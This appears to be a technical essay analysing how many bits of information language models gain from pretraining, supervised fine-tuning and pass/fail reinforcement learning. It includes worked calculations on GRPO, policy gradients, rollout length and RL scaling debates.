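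Pretraining text has the same problem, and marking the useful passages can help. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as many tokens of junk. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut the model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced that loss to a factor of two. The token let the model treat those passages differently from the rest, even though the model was never told they were useful.

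### Human answers and copied reasoning

An answer written by a person can contain facts or methods that the model would never produce. But it is usually short and leaves out the failed attempts and checks behind it. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay similarly argues that pretraining text may include instructions for a task but not the thinking that would teach a model to correct its own mistakes. Much of the surprisal may also come from style, because human wording differs from the model's.

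A reasoning trace from another model, the teacher, can run to thousands of tokens and include false starts and corrections. SFT then trains the student model on each step, including how the teacher noticed an error and what it tried next. But a trace also contains many arbitrary choices, because the teacher picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The average surprisal of a teacher's token has two parts:

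average surprisal = entropy of the teacher's choice + KL divergence of the teacher from the student.

Suppose that both models would begin the next sentence with "So" or "Therefore", each with a probability of 50%. The token has a surprisal of 1 bit, but the divergence is zero because the student's probabilities already match the teacher's. Now suppose that the teacher converts minutes to hours 90% of the time and divides immediately the other 10%, while the student does the reverse. The average surprisal is 3.00 bits, of which 0.47 come from the teacher's random choice and 2.54 from the difference between the models.

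Finzi and colleagues use this difference in their more rigorous measure of what a model has learned. They train a student on tokens sampled from a teacher and count only about as much information per token as the KL divergence, because any other sample from the teacher would have worked just as well. The divergence is therefore a better estimate than surprisal of what a student can learn by copying a trace, though it still includes the teacher's verbal habits and mistakes along with its skill. The same calculation can't be done for a human-written answer, because nobody knows what probabilities the writer would have given to the words she didn't choose.

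## Learning from one verdict per output

RL with an outcome reward gives the model no answer to copy. The model no longer has to learn the quirks of someone else's wording, but it also gets very little information about what it should have written.

### The limit on a pass/fail verdict

Suppose a model is learning about some fact S, such as the correct answer to a problem, and its only evidence is one rollout and the verdict on it. The information that this evidence provides about S has two parts:

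I(S; rollout and verdict) = I(S; rollout) + I(S; verdict | rollout).

The rollout alone provides no new information, because the model wrote it using only its existing weights and random sampling. The verdict can provide no more information than there was uncertainty about it beforehand. For a task with pass rate p, that uncertainty is at most H(p), the binary entropy, which never exceeds 1 bit. The training program calculates the weight update from the rollout and the verdict, so by the data-processing inequality the same limit applies to the update, even if it changes every weight.

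The verdict can also provide less than H(p). If a rollout runs out of tokens before reaching an answer, it is bound to fail, so the verdict adds no information. A model that searches the web or runs code also receives outside text during the rollout. This text may contain information about S, which the limit doesn't cover because it applies only to the verdict.

| Pass rate p | Surprisal of a pass, −log2 p | Surprisal of a fail, −log2(1−p) | Average, H(p) |
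|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 0.1 | 3.32 bits | 0.152 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.64 bits | 0.0145 bits | 0.081 bits |
| 0.001 | 9.97 bits | 0.0014 bits | 0.011 bits |

At a pass rate of 0.001, a pass provides about ten times as much information as it does at 0.5, but it occurs 500 times less often. On average, a thousand rollouts would include one pass, which provides 9.97 bits, and 999 fails, which together provide 1.44 bits. The total is 11.4 bits, compared with 1,000 bits from the same number of rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5.

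The number of rollouts needed to find a success matters for SFT too. If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, a successful example provides 6.64 bits by this measure. A person who writes the example provides all 6.64 bits at once. Developers can also sample from the model and keep only correct answers, as DeepSeek did for most of R1's SFT examples. At a 1% success rate, this takes about 100 rollouts per correct answer, so each rollout yields 0.066 bits.

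### Groups with no success

The usual way to train a language model on verdicts is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group. In a group of 16 rollouts on a task with a pass rate of 0.01, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^16, or 85.1%. There is a 13.8% chance of exactly one pass and a 1.1% chance of more than one.

If one rollout passes, the average reward is 0.0625, so that rollout gets an advantage of +0.9375 and each of the others gets −0.0625. If none pass, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. If all the questions in one of R1-Zero's batches were this hard, about 27 of the 32 questions, and so about 436 of the 512 rollouts, would have no effect on the weights.

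*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the general formula. At a pass rate of p, a group of G rollouts has no success with probability (1−p)^G, so when p is small, the chance of a useful group is roughly G × p. With groups of 16, raising the pass rate from 1% to 2% would therefore almost double the share of useful groups, from 14.9% to 27.6%. Groups in which every rollout passes are also useless to GRPO, so a pass rate of 99% wastes as many groups as a pass rate of 1%.

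In practice, a large share of groups is wasted. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) used groups of 16, and nearly 45% of them had no success early in training. About 35% still had none at the end. Smaller groups are more likely to have identical verdicts. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on short programming problems in groups of four, and 74% of the groups produced no advantage. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) also used groups of four, with a much larger model on grade-school mathematics, and reports that the outputs all passed or all failed in 69% of them.

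A group in which every rollout fails still provides some information. Sixteen failures at a pass rate of 0.01 have a total surprisal of 0.23 bits, and such groups account for about 15% of the information that the verdicts provide on average. GRPO loses this information by subtracting the group's average reward. *Gradient Starvation* proposes a "sign" advantage that stays nonzero when every rollout fails, and proves that the expected update from these groups raises the chance of at least one success in G attempts.

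The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gets no learning signal from groups of rollouts that all fail, but it gives harder tasks more weight when a rollout succeeds. In tests on mazes and grade-school mathematics, it kept finding at least one correct rollout on a larger share of tasks than GRPO did.

Sixteen verdicts may also provide much less than sixteen times the information in one. Suppose a problem has a single correct answer and the checker grades only the final answer. If all 16 rollouts end in "42", their verdicts provide no more information than one verdict would. If the rollouts give M different answers, the verdicts can only show which of these is correct or that none is. There are then M + 1 possible outcomes, so the verdicts provide at most log2(M+1) bits, or 4.09 bits when all 16 answers differ.

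### Tasks of middling difficulty

Developers therefore have a reason to choose tasks that the model solves only some of the time. At a pass rate of 0.5, a verdict provides the most information, and a group of 16 outputs almost never receives identical verdicts.

*DRIFT* (2026) uses full-strength GRPO only for problems with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8, where at least 83.2% of groups should contain both passing and failing rollouts. That percentage matches groups of eight rollouts, and with groups of 16 it would be 97%.

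*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) tries to keep the pass rate, p, near 0.5 by giving the model the opening part of a solution and adjusting its length. It gives two reasons, while noting that neither is a proof. The variance of the rewards, p(1−p), is greatest at 0.5, and so is the number of pairs that contrast a pass with a fail. A group of 16 outputs has 64 such pairs when eight pass, but only 15 when one passes.

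Self-play, in which a program plays against a copy of itself, produces the same balance without anyone selecting tasks. Because the opponent is always equally strong, the win rate stays near 50% however good the program becomes. Dwarkesh Patel makes this point in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay mentioned earlier.

The best pass rate for learning is not necessarily 0.5, though. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers RL with a KL penalty of strength β, and measures how far the starting model is from the best model for a given task. It proves that this distance is at least some amount proportional to p(1−p), which peaks at 0.5. But this is only a lower bound. For a reward of 0 or 1, the divergence itself, in nats, is

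ln(1 − p + p × e^(1/β)) − p/β.

This peaks near 0.5 only if the penalty is strong. With β = 0.1, it peaks at a pass rate of about 0.1, so the model can learn more from a task it usually fails, provided that the group contains a success.

Developers also have reasons to train outside the middle range. Ord points out that many practical uses need reliability above 99%, and training for that may require tasks the model already completes almost every time. At a pass rate of 99%, each verdict provides 0.081 bits, the same as at 1%.

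### Bits per generated token

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord divides the one-bit limit by the length of a rollout. He estimates that long mathematical reasoning takes more than 10,000 tokens per rollout, so RL provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, or 0.0001 bits per token. Long agent tasks take at least a million tokens, so RL provides less than 1 bit per million tokens. These figures apply to the later and harder part of training, because models usually train first on shorter rollouts, which provide more information per token.

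Recipes from 2026 span much of the range between Ord's two cases. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models with 12 and 14 billion weights on 16 rollouts per prompt, each up to 16,384 tokens long. At 512 prompts per step, the model could write up to 134 million tokens to receive 8,192 verdicts. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, describe steps of hundreds of thousands of tokens, where generating the rollouts uses most of the computing resources. At the longer end, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) claims that a single rollout is now often hundreds of thousands of tokens long, but gives no measurements. The table uses 200,000 tokens for that claim.

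| Tokens per rollout | Bits per million tokens at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 47 | 8.1 |
| 16,384 | 61 | 29 | 4.9 |
| 200,000 | 5 | 2.3 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

The pass rate can matter as much as the length of the rollout. A 10,000-token rollout on a task the model solves 1% of the time provides only slightly more information per token than a 200,000-token rollout on a task it solves half the time.

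These limits apply to pass/fail rewards. Ord notes that a reward with more possible values could carry more information, up to 32 bits for a 32-bit number, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

Ord also warns that the value of information depends on its content. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* bases its whole explanation of RL's success on this point. It argues that pretraining provides a lot of information, most of it irrelevant to any particular task, whereas RL provides a few bits that all bear on whether the task succeeded. It also claims that RL often produces strong gains within ten steps. With 512 rollouts per step, as in R1-Zero's training, ten steps would provide at most 5,120 bits.

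The essay is explicitly speculative, and its claim that all of RL's information is useful is too strong, since a passing verdict can also reward mistakes that cancel out. But a few bits could be enough if the model already has the skill and only has to use it more often. According to the essay, RL could not teach a language from scratch, and one purpose of midtraining is to raise the pass rate until RL has enough successes to learn from.

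### Patel's comparison with supervised learning

Patel combines the cost of a rollout and the information it provides in one formula:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample.

Most complaints about RL's efficiency concern the number of samples (rollouts) per FLOP (a single arithmetic operation), because each rollout takes so much computing. For R1-Zero, one rollout took about as much GPU time as pretraining on 105,000 tokens. At 3 bits per token, those tokens would offer 315,000 bits, while the rollout's verdict offers at most one. Even at 0.06 bits per token, the lower estimate of what pretraining stores, the model would store 6,300 bits from them. GPU time is only a rough substitute for FLOPs, since generating text uses a GPU less efficiently than pretraining does.

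Patel adds a comparison of the bits per sample. He imagines a task whose answer is one token. Supervised learning, his term for pretraining and SFT, reveals the correct token, which provides −log2 p bits if the model gave it a probability of p. RL reveals only whether the model's guess was correct, which provides H(p) bits on average. RL does not look bad when plotted against p on a linear scale. H(p) is above half a bit when the pass rate p is between 0.11 and 0.89, and it exceeds −log2 p when p is above 0.5.

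Patel argues that this picture is misleading, because a model has to pass through many very low pass rates before it becomes good at anything. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts at a pass rate of 0.00001. On a logarithmic scale, it is five tenfold gains away from 1, and H(p) stays below half a bit until the last one. At the start, supervised learning provides 16.6 bits per sample and RL provides 0.00018.

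He adds that low pass rates make training erratic, because a batch either has no successes and provides almost no information, or has a rare success that causes a sudden large update. At a pass rate of 0.00001, a model would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The logarithmic scale assumes that each tenfold gain in pass rate takes the same amount of compute. This does not follow from the power laws that relate compute to performance, although Patel says it does. If the pass rate followed a power law, each tenfold gain would multiply the total compute by the same factor, so each would take more compute than the last.

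Several readers also objected that scaling laws describe loss, not pass rate. One added that the error rate, rather than the pass rate, roughly follows a power law, and only when the pass rate is already high. Another cited the conventional wisdom that going from 90% to 99% is as hard as going from zero to 90%. A chart based on that rule would stretch the range of high pass rates instead of low ones. RL would still get little information per verdict at high pass rates, because H(p) also approaches zero as p approaches 1.

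A toy model suggests that Patel's assumption suits supervised learning better than RL. Let the pass rate depend on one adjustable number x, as p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and let training move x along the gradient:

- Supervised learning maximises log p, so p grows at the rate p(1−p)². When p is small this is roughly p, which means exponential growth, and each tenfold gain takes the same time.
- RL maximises p itself, so p grows at the rate p²(1−p)², or roughly p² when p is small. Going from 0.001 to 0.01 takes about ten times as long as going from 0.01 to 0.1.

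A real model has billions of weights and may improve on one task by training on another, so the toy model cannot predict how much training a real model would need. But it suggests that Patel's scale, if anything, understates how hard RL is at low pass rates.

Readers also challenged the comparison between −log2 p and H(p). Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the model gives the correct one a probability of 10%. By Patel's formulas, supervised learning provides 3.32 bits and RL provides 0.469. But if the model guesses one answer and fails, the other must be correct, so RL reveals the correct answer just as supervised learning does.

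The discrepancy arises because −log2 p is the surprisal of one particular outcome, while H(p) is an average over passing and failing. A fair comparison averages both over the answers the model considers possible. In one reader's example, the model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three answers. Revealing the correct answer provides 1.49 bits on average. A verdict on a guess provides 1 bit if the model guesses the first answer, 0.88 bits for the second and 0.72 bits for the third. If the model samples its guess from these probabilities, the verdict provides 0.91 bits on average.

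With two possible answers, a verdict provides as much information on average as the correct answer, and with more possible answers it provides less. The objection therefore removes RL's apparent advantage at pass rates above 0.5 in Patel's chart. RL's disadvantage at low pass rates remains, because a model that assigns equal probability to 100,000 answers still gets 16.6 bits from the correct answer and an average of 0.00018 bits from a verdict. Patel's main conclusion still holds for tasks with many possible answers.

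His one-token example also leaves out the steps that lead to the answer. A full worked solution can add hundreds of bits, though many of them may be as irrelevant as the greeting in the train problem.

### Whether low efficiency explains poor scaling

If RL provides so little information, we might expect its results to improve slowly as developers use more compute for it. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* finds slow improvement in charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models. For o1, the first of them, using 100 times as much compute for RL raised the score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. Using 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the slope of the RL chart, a gain that large would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart covering both o1 and o3 shows a similar slope, as the score rose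 from about 26% to 88% when RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord uses two earlier estimates that using 1,000 times as much compute to answer questions improves a model about as much as using 100 times as much to train it. He concludes that RL compute would have to grow about a million-fold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is the size of the jump between successive GPT models up to GPT-4. He says this is an educated guess, and the RL curves come from only one company and one competition.

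Ord wrote that this poor scaling "fits with the extreme information inefficiency of RL training", which he put at less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. In the discussion of his original post, *How Well Does RL Scale*, a reader objected that a constant factor cannot explain a shallower slope. Suppose that a model's score rises with compute C as a + b log10 C. If training becomes 10,000 times less efficient, the score becomes

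a + b log10(C/10,000) = (a − 4b) + b log10 C.

The line is lower by 4b, but its slope is still b. Multiplying the compute by 100 produces the same gain as before.

The same applies to the S-shaped curve in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025):

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach the score halfway between them, and B sets the steepness. A constant 10,000-fold loss of efficiency multiplies C_mid by 10,000 and leaves A and B unchanged.

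Inefficiency can flatten the curve only if it gets worse during training, and faster for RL than for pretraining. The reader suggested three ways this might happen. Verdicts become more predictable as accuracy approaches 100%, rollouts get longer, and the model may overfit to its training tasks, so that what it learns from them helps less on the benchmark.

If the training tasks were about as hard as the benchmark, predictable verdicts could not explain much of the slope in OpenAI's charts. H(p) is 0.72 bits at a pass rate of 20%, 1 bit at 50% and 0.72 bits again at 80%, so the information per verdict would hardly change. A mixture of very easy and very hard tasks could have the same average pass rate but provide much less information per verdict.

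Ord replied that he had meant to suggest a qualitative connection, and agreed that the theory did not seem to have the right shape to explain the evidence. But he thought longer rollouts could account for part of the slope. In DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, the average rollout grew by roughly one token per step, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute provides only ten times as many steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is then half what it would be with rollouts of constant length.

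The reader accepted this and added that, more generally, if rollout length grows as the k-th power of the number of steps, the slope falls by a factor of k + 1. He expected RL to need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pretraining, not three times as many. He also suggested controlling rollout length as a possible remedy.

For R1-Zero, a factor of two is slightly too high, because its rollouts started at 500 tokens instead of zero. If their length grew steadily from 500 to 9,000 tokens, going from step 800 to step 8,000 would multiply the total tokens by about 51, compared with 100 if length were exactly proportional to the step number. This reduces the slope by a factor of 1.7. From step 80 to step 8,000, the factor is about 1.5. These figures assume that every token takes the same compute, although tokens late in a long rollout take more.

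Ord's other assumption, that performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, has some support. Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model's pass rate on training tasks rose this way during RL.

But a straight line may be only the middle of an S-curve. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, and both fitted almost equally well. When they continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included coding flattened towards a ceiling. So a run can flatten because it is approaching its ceiling, not only because each token provides less information.

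## How one reward changes the whole model

A pass/fail verdict provides at most one bit of information, but the resulting update can change every weight in the model, or 32 billion weights for Olmo 3 32B. The update formula shows how one bit can change so many weights.

### The policy gradient

RL tries to increase the model's average reward. For a prompt x, this is

J = Σ π(y | x) R(y),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes the output y, R(y) is the reward for it, and the sum covers every output the model could write. No computer could go through them all. As the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, training programs instead estimate the average from a sample of rollouts.

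To increase J, the program needs to know how J changes with each weight. Writing ∇ for this rate of change, the gradient is the sum of ∇π(y | x) R(y), because the weights affect J only through the probabilities. By a rule of calculus, ∇π equals π ∇log π, so

∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x).

This is also an average over the model's own outputs, so we can estimate it from a sample of rollouts. For each rollout, the program calculates ∇log π, the direction to move the weights to make that rollout more probable, and multiplies it by the reward. This method, REINFORCE, is the simplest policy gradient.

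The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π over the model's outputs is zero. Developers can therefore subtract a fixed baseline b from every reward without changing the average gradient. According to *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), they do this to reduce variance, which is how much the gradient estimate differs by chance from batch to batch.

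The probability of a rollout is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The update from one rollout, before the learning rate scales it, is

G = (R(y) − b) × [∇log π(y_1 | x) + ∇log π(y_2 | x, y_1) + …].

The number in front is the advantage. The code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* also multiplies the log-probability of the whole sequence by the reward minus a baseline.

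Take the earlier problem about a train that travels 45 kilometres in 30 minutes. Suppose that the model answers in three tokens, "Speed:", "90" and a marker that ends the answer, and that 2 of its 8 rollouts pass. This one passes, so its advantage is +0.75. If the checker had wrongly failed it and the baseline had stayed the same, the advantage would have been −0.25. The push on each chosen token's score is the advantage times 1 minus the token's probability:

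| Chosen token | Probability | Push after a pass | Push after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Speed:" | 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| "90" | 0.20 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| end marker | 0.95 | +0.04 | −0.01 |

All three tokens have the same advantage, but "90" gets the largest push because the model was least likely to choose it. The calculation doesn't take into account that "90" is the part that matters, so if "Speed:" had been less likely than "90", it would have received the larger push.

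Backpropagation then turns these pushes into changes to the weights. Suppose the three tokens' gradients are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3 for one weight, which add up to 0.6, and −0.2, 0.5 and 0 for another, which add up to 0.3. A pass moves the two weights by 0.45 and 0.225, and a fail moves them by −0.15 and −0.075. A fail moves every weight in the model in the opposite direction from a pass, and a third as far. Once the rollout and the baseline are fixed, only two updates are possible, and both lie on the same line.

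### The argument for O(1) bits per rollout

John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines express this as a limit on mutual information. They write the update as G = S × Adv, where S is ∇log π for the whole rollout and Adv is the advantage. The unknown that the model is learning about is the reward function R, the rule that decides which outputs earn a reward. The "history" is the current weights and everything that happened earlier in training. Then

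I(G; R | history) ≤ I(S, Adv; R | history) = I(Adv; R | S, history) ≤ H(Adv).

The first step follows from the data-processing inequality. The equality holds because the rollout alone provides no information about R, and the last step holds because no signal can provide more information than its entropy.

If the advantage can take B different values, its entropy is at most log2 B bits. Schulman and colleagues describe this as O(1) bits per rollout, meaning the limit does not grow with the size of the model or the length of the rollout. They count one bit for each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, which gives 5.3 million bits, or about 0.67 megabytes, for its whole RL run.

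A group baseline makes the information harder to count because each rollout's advantage also depends on the other rollouts' rewards. With eight pass/fail rollouts, an advantage can take 15 different values, so its entropy could be as high as 3.9 bits. But all eight advantages are calculated from the same eight rewards, so together they provide at most 8 bits. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues count information per prompt for this reason. For k rollouts, they put the useful information at k times the entropy of one reward, which is at most k bits for pass/fail rewards.

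Yingru Li reached a similar limit in *Information Bandwidth in Reinforcement Learning*. *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Qi Lu, 2025) reports that Li's limit for a single advantage per rollout is also log2 B, but with B as the batch size. That cannot be right in general, because a batch of one would provide log2 1 = 0 bits, whereas a single verdict with a fixed baseline can provide one bit. The formula works if B is the number of values the advantage can take, as in Schulman and colleagues' version.

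Li also considers giving each step of a rollout its own advantage. Lu explains that this raises the limit to the entropy of the whole sequence of rewards. If the only reward comes at the end, the limit doesn't rise, because the sequence has no more entropy than that final reward. If the program also doesn't discount later rewards, every token has the same total reward ahead of it, so treating each token as a separate decision gives the same gradient as treating the rollout as one decision.

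*STRIDE* (2026) applies the same kind of limit to the logical steps that would correct a wrong answer. It points out that a reward function gives a vast number of different reasoning paths the same score. A rollout that divided by 30 instead of 0.5 gets the same 0 as one that copied the distance wrongly.

### Why a long gradient need not carry many bits

A gradient has billions of entries and takes a lot of data to write down, but nearly all of that data follows from things the training program already had. The direction comes from the current weights and a rollout that the model wrote. Only the advantage depends on the one-bit verdict.

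Suppose someone has R1-Zero's base model, training questions, training program and random seed, but no answer key. They can generate the first 8,192 rollouts exactly as DeepSeek did. Given the verdicts on those rollouts, they can calculate the first updates, generate the next round, and repeat the process with each new set of verdicts. With pass/fail rewards and computers that repeat every calculation exactly, 0.67 megabytes of verdicts would be enough to reconstruct every weight of the final model.

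The billions of tokens in the rollouts could all be generated from a 64-bit seed. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues similarly argue that, without the rewards, the fresh text a model trains on at every step of RL contains nothing that would help it do the task better, even though RL seems to present more information than SFT on a fixed set of answers.

The optimizer, the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes, doesn't affect the limit either. Many optimizers scale each entry of the gradient according to earlier gradients. This can move the update off the original line, but the update is still calculated from the history, the rollout and the verdict.

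The argument depends on three assumptions. First, the rollout must come from the current model or from another source with no additional information about the reward function. If the rollout came from a stronger model, the model being trained could learn a great deal from the stronger model's choice of tokens, regardless of the reward. Second, the reward must have few possible values. Third, the program must calculate the update from only the rollout and the reward. Schulman and colleagues suggest that the one-bit estimate may apply only to policy gradients, because other RL algorithms train a model to predict what it will observe, which could provide much more information per episode.

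The limit also leaves out any text that the model reads through tools. Developers usually mask this text, so the model can read it but isn't trained to predict it. *Lecture 4* lists incorrect masking among the hardest bugs to find, because they don't cause an error message.

Even with a correct mask, outside information can reach the weights through the tokens the model writes next. Suppose the model looks up the plumber's telephone number from the earlier example and copies it into an answer that passes. The update makes those ten digits more probable in that context, and their 33 bits came from the web page. Little of this is likely to be stored, because a model copying a number already gives each digit a probability close to 1, so the gradient is tiny. The model could learn more from a page if it drew a less obvious conclusion and wrote that down.

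### Training on the model's own successes

Developers can also use verdicts without a policy gradient by running SFT only on the rollouts that pass, as DeepSeek did for most of R1's SFT examples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as examples of this approach. SFT computes a loss on every token, so it might seem to get far more information than RL does from the same rollouts.

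At the first update, however, the two methods have the same gradient. With rewards of 0 or 1 and no baseline, REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each failed rollout by zero. If N+ of N rollouts pass, it averages to

(1/N) × [sum of ∇log π over the passes] = (N+/N) × [average of ∇log π over the passes].

The average on the right is the SFT gradient on the successful rollouts. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves this equivalence. In the example with 2 passes out of 8, the RL update points in the same direction as the SFT update but is a quarter of the size, so quadrupling the RL learning rate would make the two updates identical. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves the same result for the average over all possible rollouts, where the scaling factor is the pass rate.

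The match requires both methods to treat length the same way. The SFT formula in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, divides each answer's gradient by the answer's length in tokens. Unless RL does the same, long answers will have more influence on its update.

SFT on the model's own successes therefore carries *selection bits*, the information about which rollouts the checker kept. With 2 passes out of 8, there are 28 pairs of rollouts that could have passed, and identifying the right pair takes 4.8 bits. If the number of passes weren't known in advance, the eight verdicts could provide up to 6.5 bits on average at a pass rate of 0.25. Suppose each rollout has 10,000 tokens and the model gave every token a probability of 90%. The SFT loss on the two passing rollouts would then total about 3,000 bits, but almost all of that comes from the randomness of the model's own sampling.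 Without the selection, the average gradient would be zero, because a model learns nothing from copying a random sample of its own outputs.

*GFT* (2026) shows that SFT on an answer from outside the model can also be written as a policy gradient, with a reward of 1 only for an output that matches the answer exactly. The program then has to multiply the gradient by 1/π, where π is the model's probability of writing the whole answer. For the average DeepSeek-R1 example, with a probability of 90% for each token, π is about 1 in 2^810. The model would need around 2^810 rollouts to find that answer by chance, so an outside answer can provide 810 bits, while an answer the model writes itself provides only the information in its reward.

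*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, the speculative essay from the previous section, claims that repeated SFT on a model's own successes works less well than RL, even though SFT gets a loss on every token. It argues that if information determined how fast a model learns, SFT should win easily. The essay gives no measurements to show that RL works better, but even if RL does, that does not refute bit-counting. Both methods learn only from the verdicts, so a correct count gives them the same limit.

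The essay concludes that RL must win because of its objective. This can't be the whole explanation either, because the gradients are the same at the first step if RL has no baseline. The methods differ in what they do after that step and in how they use failures:

- *Fresh rollouts.* If SFT makes many updates on one set of successes, only the first is a policy-gradient step. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* shows that the later ones move the model towards a fixed target, the starting model's outputs with the failures removed. REINFORCE generates new rollouts after every update. SFT could do the same, and the difference would then disappear.
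- *Failures.* With a baseline, RL makes failed rollouts less probable, while SFT ignores them. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* finds that updates from successes and failures have opposite effects on the entropy of the model's outputs, so leaving out the failures removes one side of that balance.

Ignoring failures has an advantage when the rollouts come from an older model. A good output's probability can't rise above 1, but training can lower a bad output's log-probability without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes how this unlimited decrease can make a model fail catastrophically, and notes that removing the failures keeps training stable.

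### Bits received and change in behaviour

The number of bits a model receives also differs from how far its behaviour moves. Suppose that SFT on successes runs until the model produces only successful outputs, in the same proportions as before. Each successful output is then 1/p times as probable as it was, where p is the original pass rate, so the KL divergence from the old model to the new one is

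log2(1/p) bits.

At a pass rate of 1/8, a success alone provides 3 bits. Each verdict provides 0.54 bits on average, and it takes eight rollouts on average to find a success, so the model receives up to 4.35 bits for each successful output. This is more than 3 bits because the failures provide information too.

These figures are for a single prompt. Suppose the model fails 7 out of 8 problems about trains because it does not convert minutes to hours, and a few dozen verdicts teach it to convert them every time. Its behaviour would then move by 3 bits on every such problem. Over a million of them, the divergence would add up to 3 million bits, although the model had received only a few dozen. A large change in behaviour is therefore not evidence that training provided a lot of information.

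If a reward model gives each output a finely graded score, developers can instead use best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs. The chance that an output at a given rank is the best of n depends only on the rank. Let u be the share of the model's outputs that score lower. Selection multiplies the probability of an output by n × u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the KL divergence:

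ln n − (n−1)/n nats.

For n = 8, this is 2.08 − 0.875 = 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits. Identifying which of the eight outputs won takes log2 8 = 3 bits, so the behaviour changes by less than the information in the selection. Some of that information is only luck, since the winner may be a mediocre output that happened to appear in a weak group.

The formula assumes that no two outputs have the same score. With pass/fail rewards, ties are common and the divergence is smaller. At a pass rate of 1/8, the best of eight outputs passes 66% of the time, and the divergence is 1.11 bits if the program breaks ties at random.

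### Signal and noise

None of this explains why RL should work quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that RL's few bits are all signal, while pretraining's include irrelevant details that act as noise. It compares RL with the drop in learning rate near the end of pretraining, when the loss often falls suddenly because smaller steps let the model make fine adjustments that noise had drowned out. According to the essay, RL makes similarly fine adjustments, but only for a narrow set of tasks. This would also explain why RL can improve one skill dramatically and leave others unchanged.

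Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues give a more specific mechanism. Features of an output that help it succeed are correlated with the reward, and irrelevant features are not. As the model writes more rollouts, the updates towards helpful features add up, while those towards irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

Suppose the model begins half of its answers with "Great question!" and converts minutes to hours in half of them. The two choices are independent, and an answer passes only if it makes the conversion. RL uses 512 rollouts with a baseline of 0.5. If a choice has probability p, the push towards it is the advantage times (1 − p) when the model made that choice, and the advantage times −p when it did not. For the conversion, the push is +0.25 in every rollout, since a pass rewards making the conversion and a fail penalizes leaving it out. For the greeting, it is +0.25 or −0.25 at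 random.

| Training data | Total push towards the conversion | Typical push on the greeting |
|---|---|---|
| RL on 512 rollouts, with a baseline | 128 | 6, in either direction |
| SFT on the 256 rollouts that passed | 128 | 8, in either direction |
| SFT on 256 outside answers that all have the greeting | 128 | 128, towards it |

SFT on the model's own successes also separates the conversion from the greeting, with only slightly more noise than RL, because the checker selected those answers only for the conversion. SFT fails to separate the two only when it trains on outside answers that all contain both. This fits the experiment by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, in which SFT used answers from another source, but it does not support the essay's broader claim that a loss on every token is the problem.

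The calculation also suggests that a baseline should matter most when the pass rate, p, is high. For an irrelevant feature, the variance of the push is proportional to p without a baseline and to p(1−p) with one, while the push towards the conversion is the same. SFT on successes, which has no baseline, would therefore need 1/(1−p) times as many rollouts to match RL's signal-to-noise ratio. That is about 1.1 times as many at a pass rate of 0.1, and 10 times as many at 0.9. If noise explains why such SFT falls behind RL, the gap should be widest on tasks that the model already usually solves.

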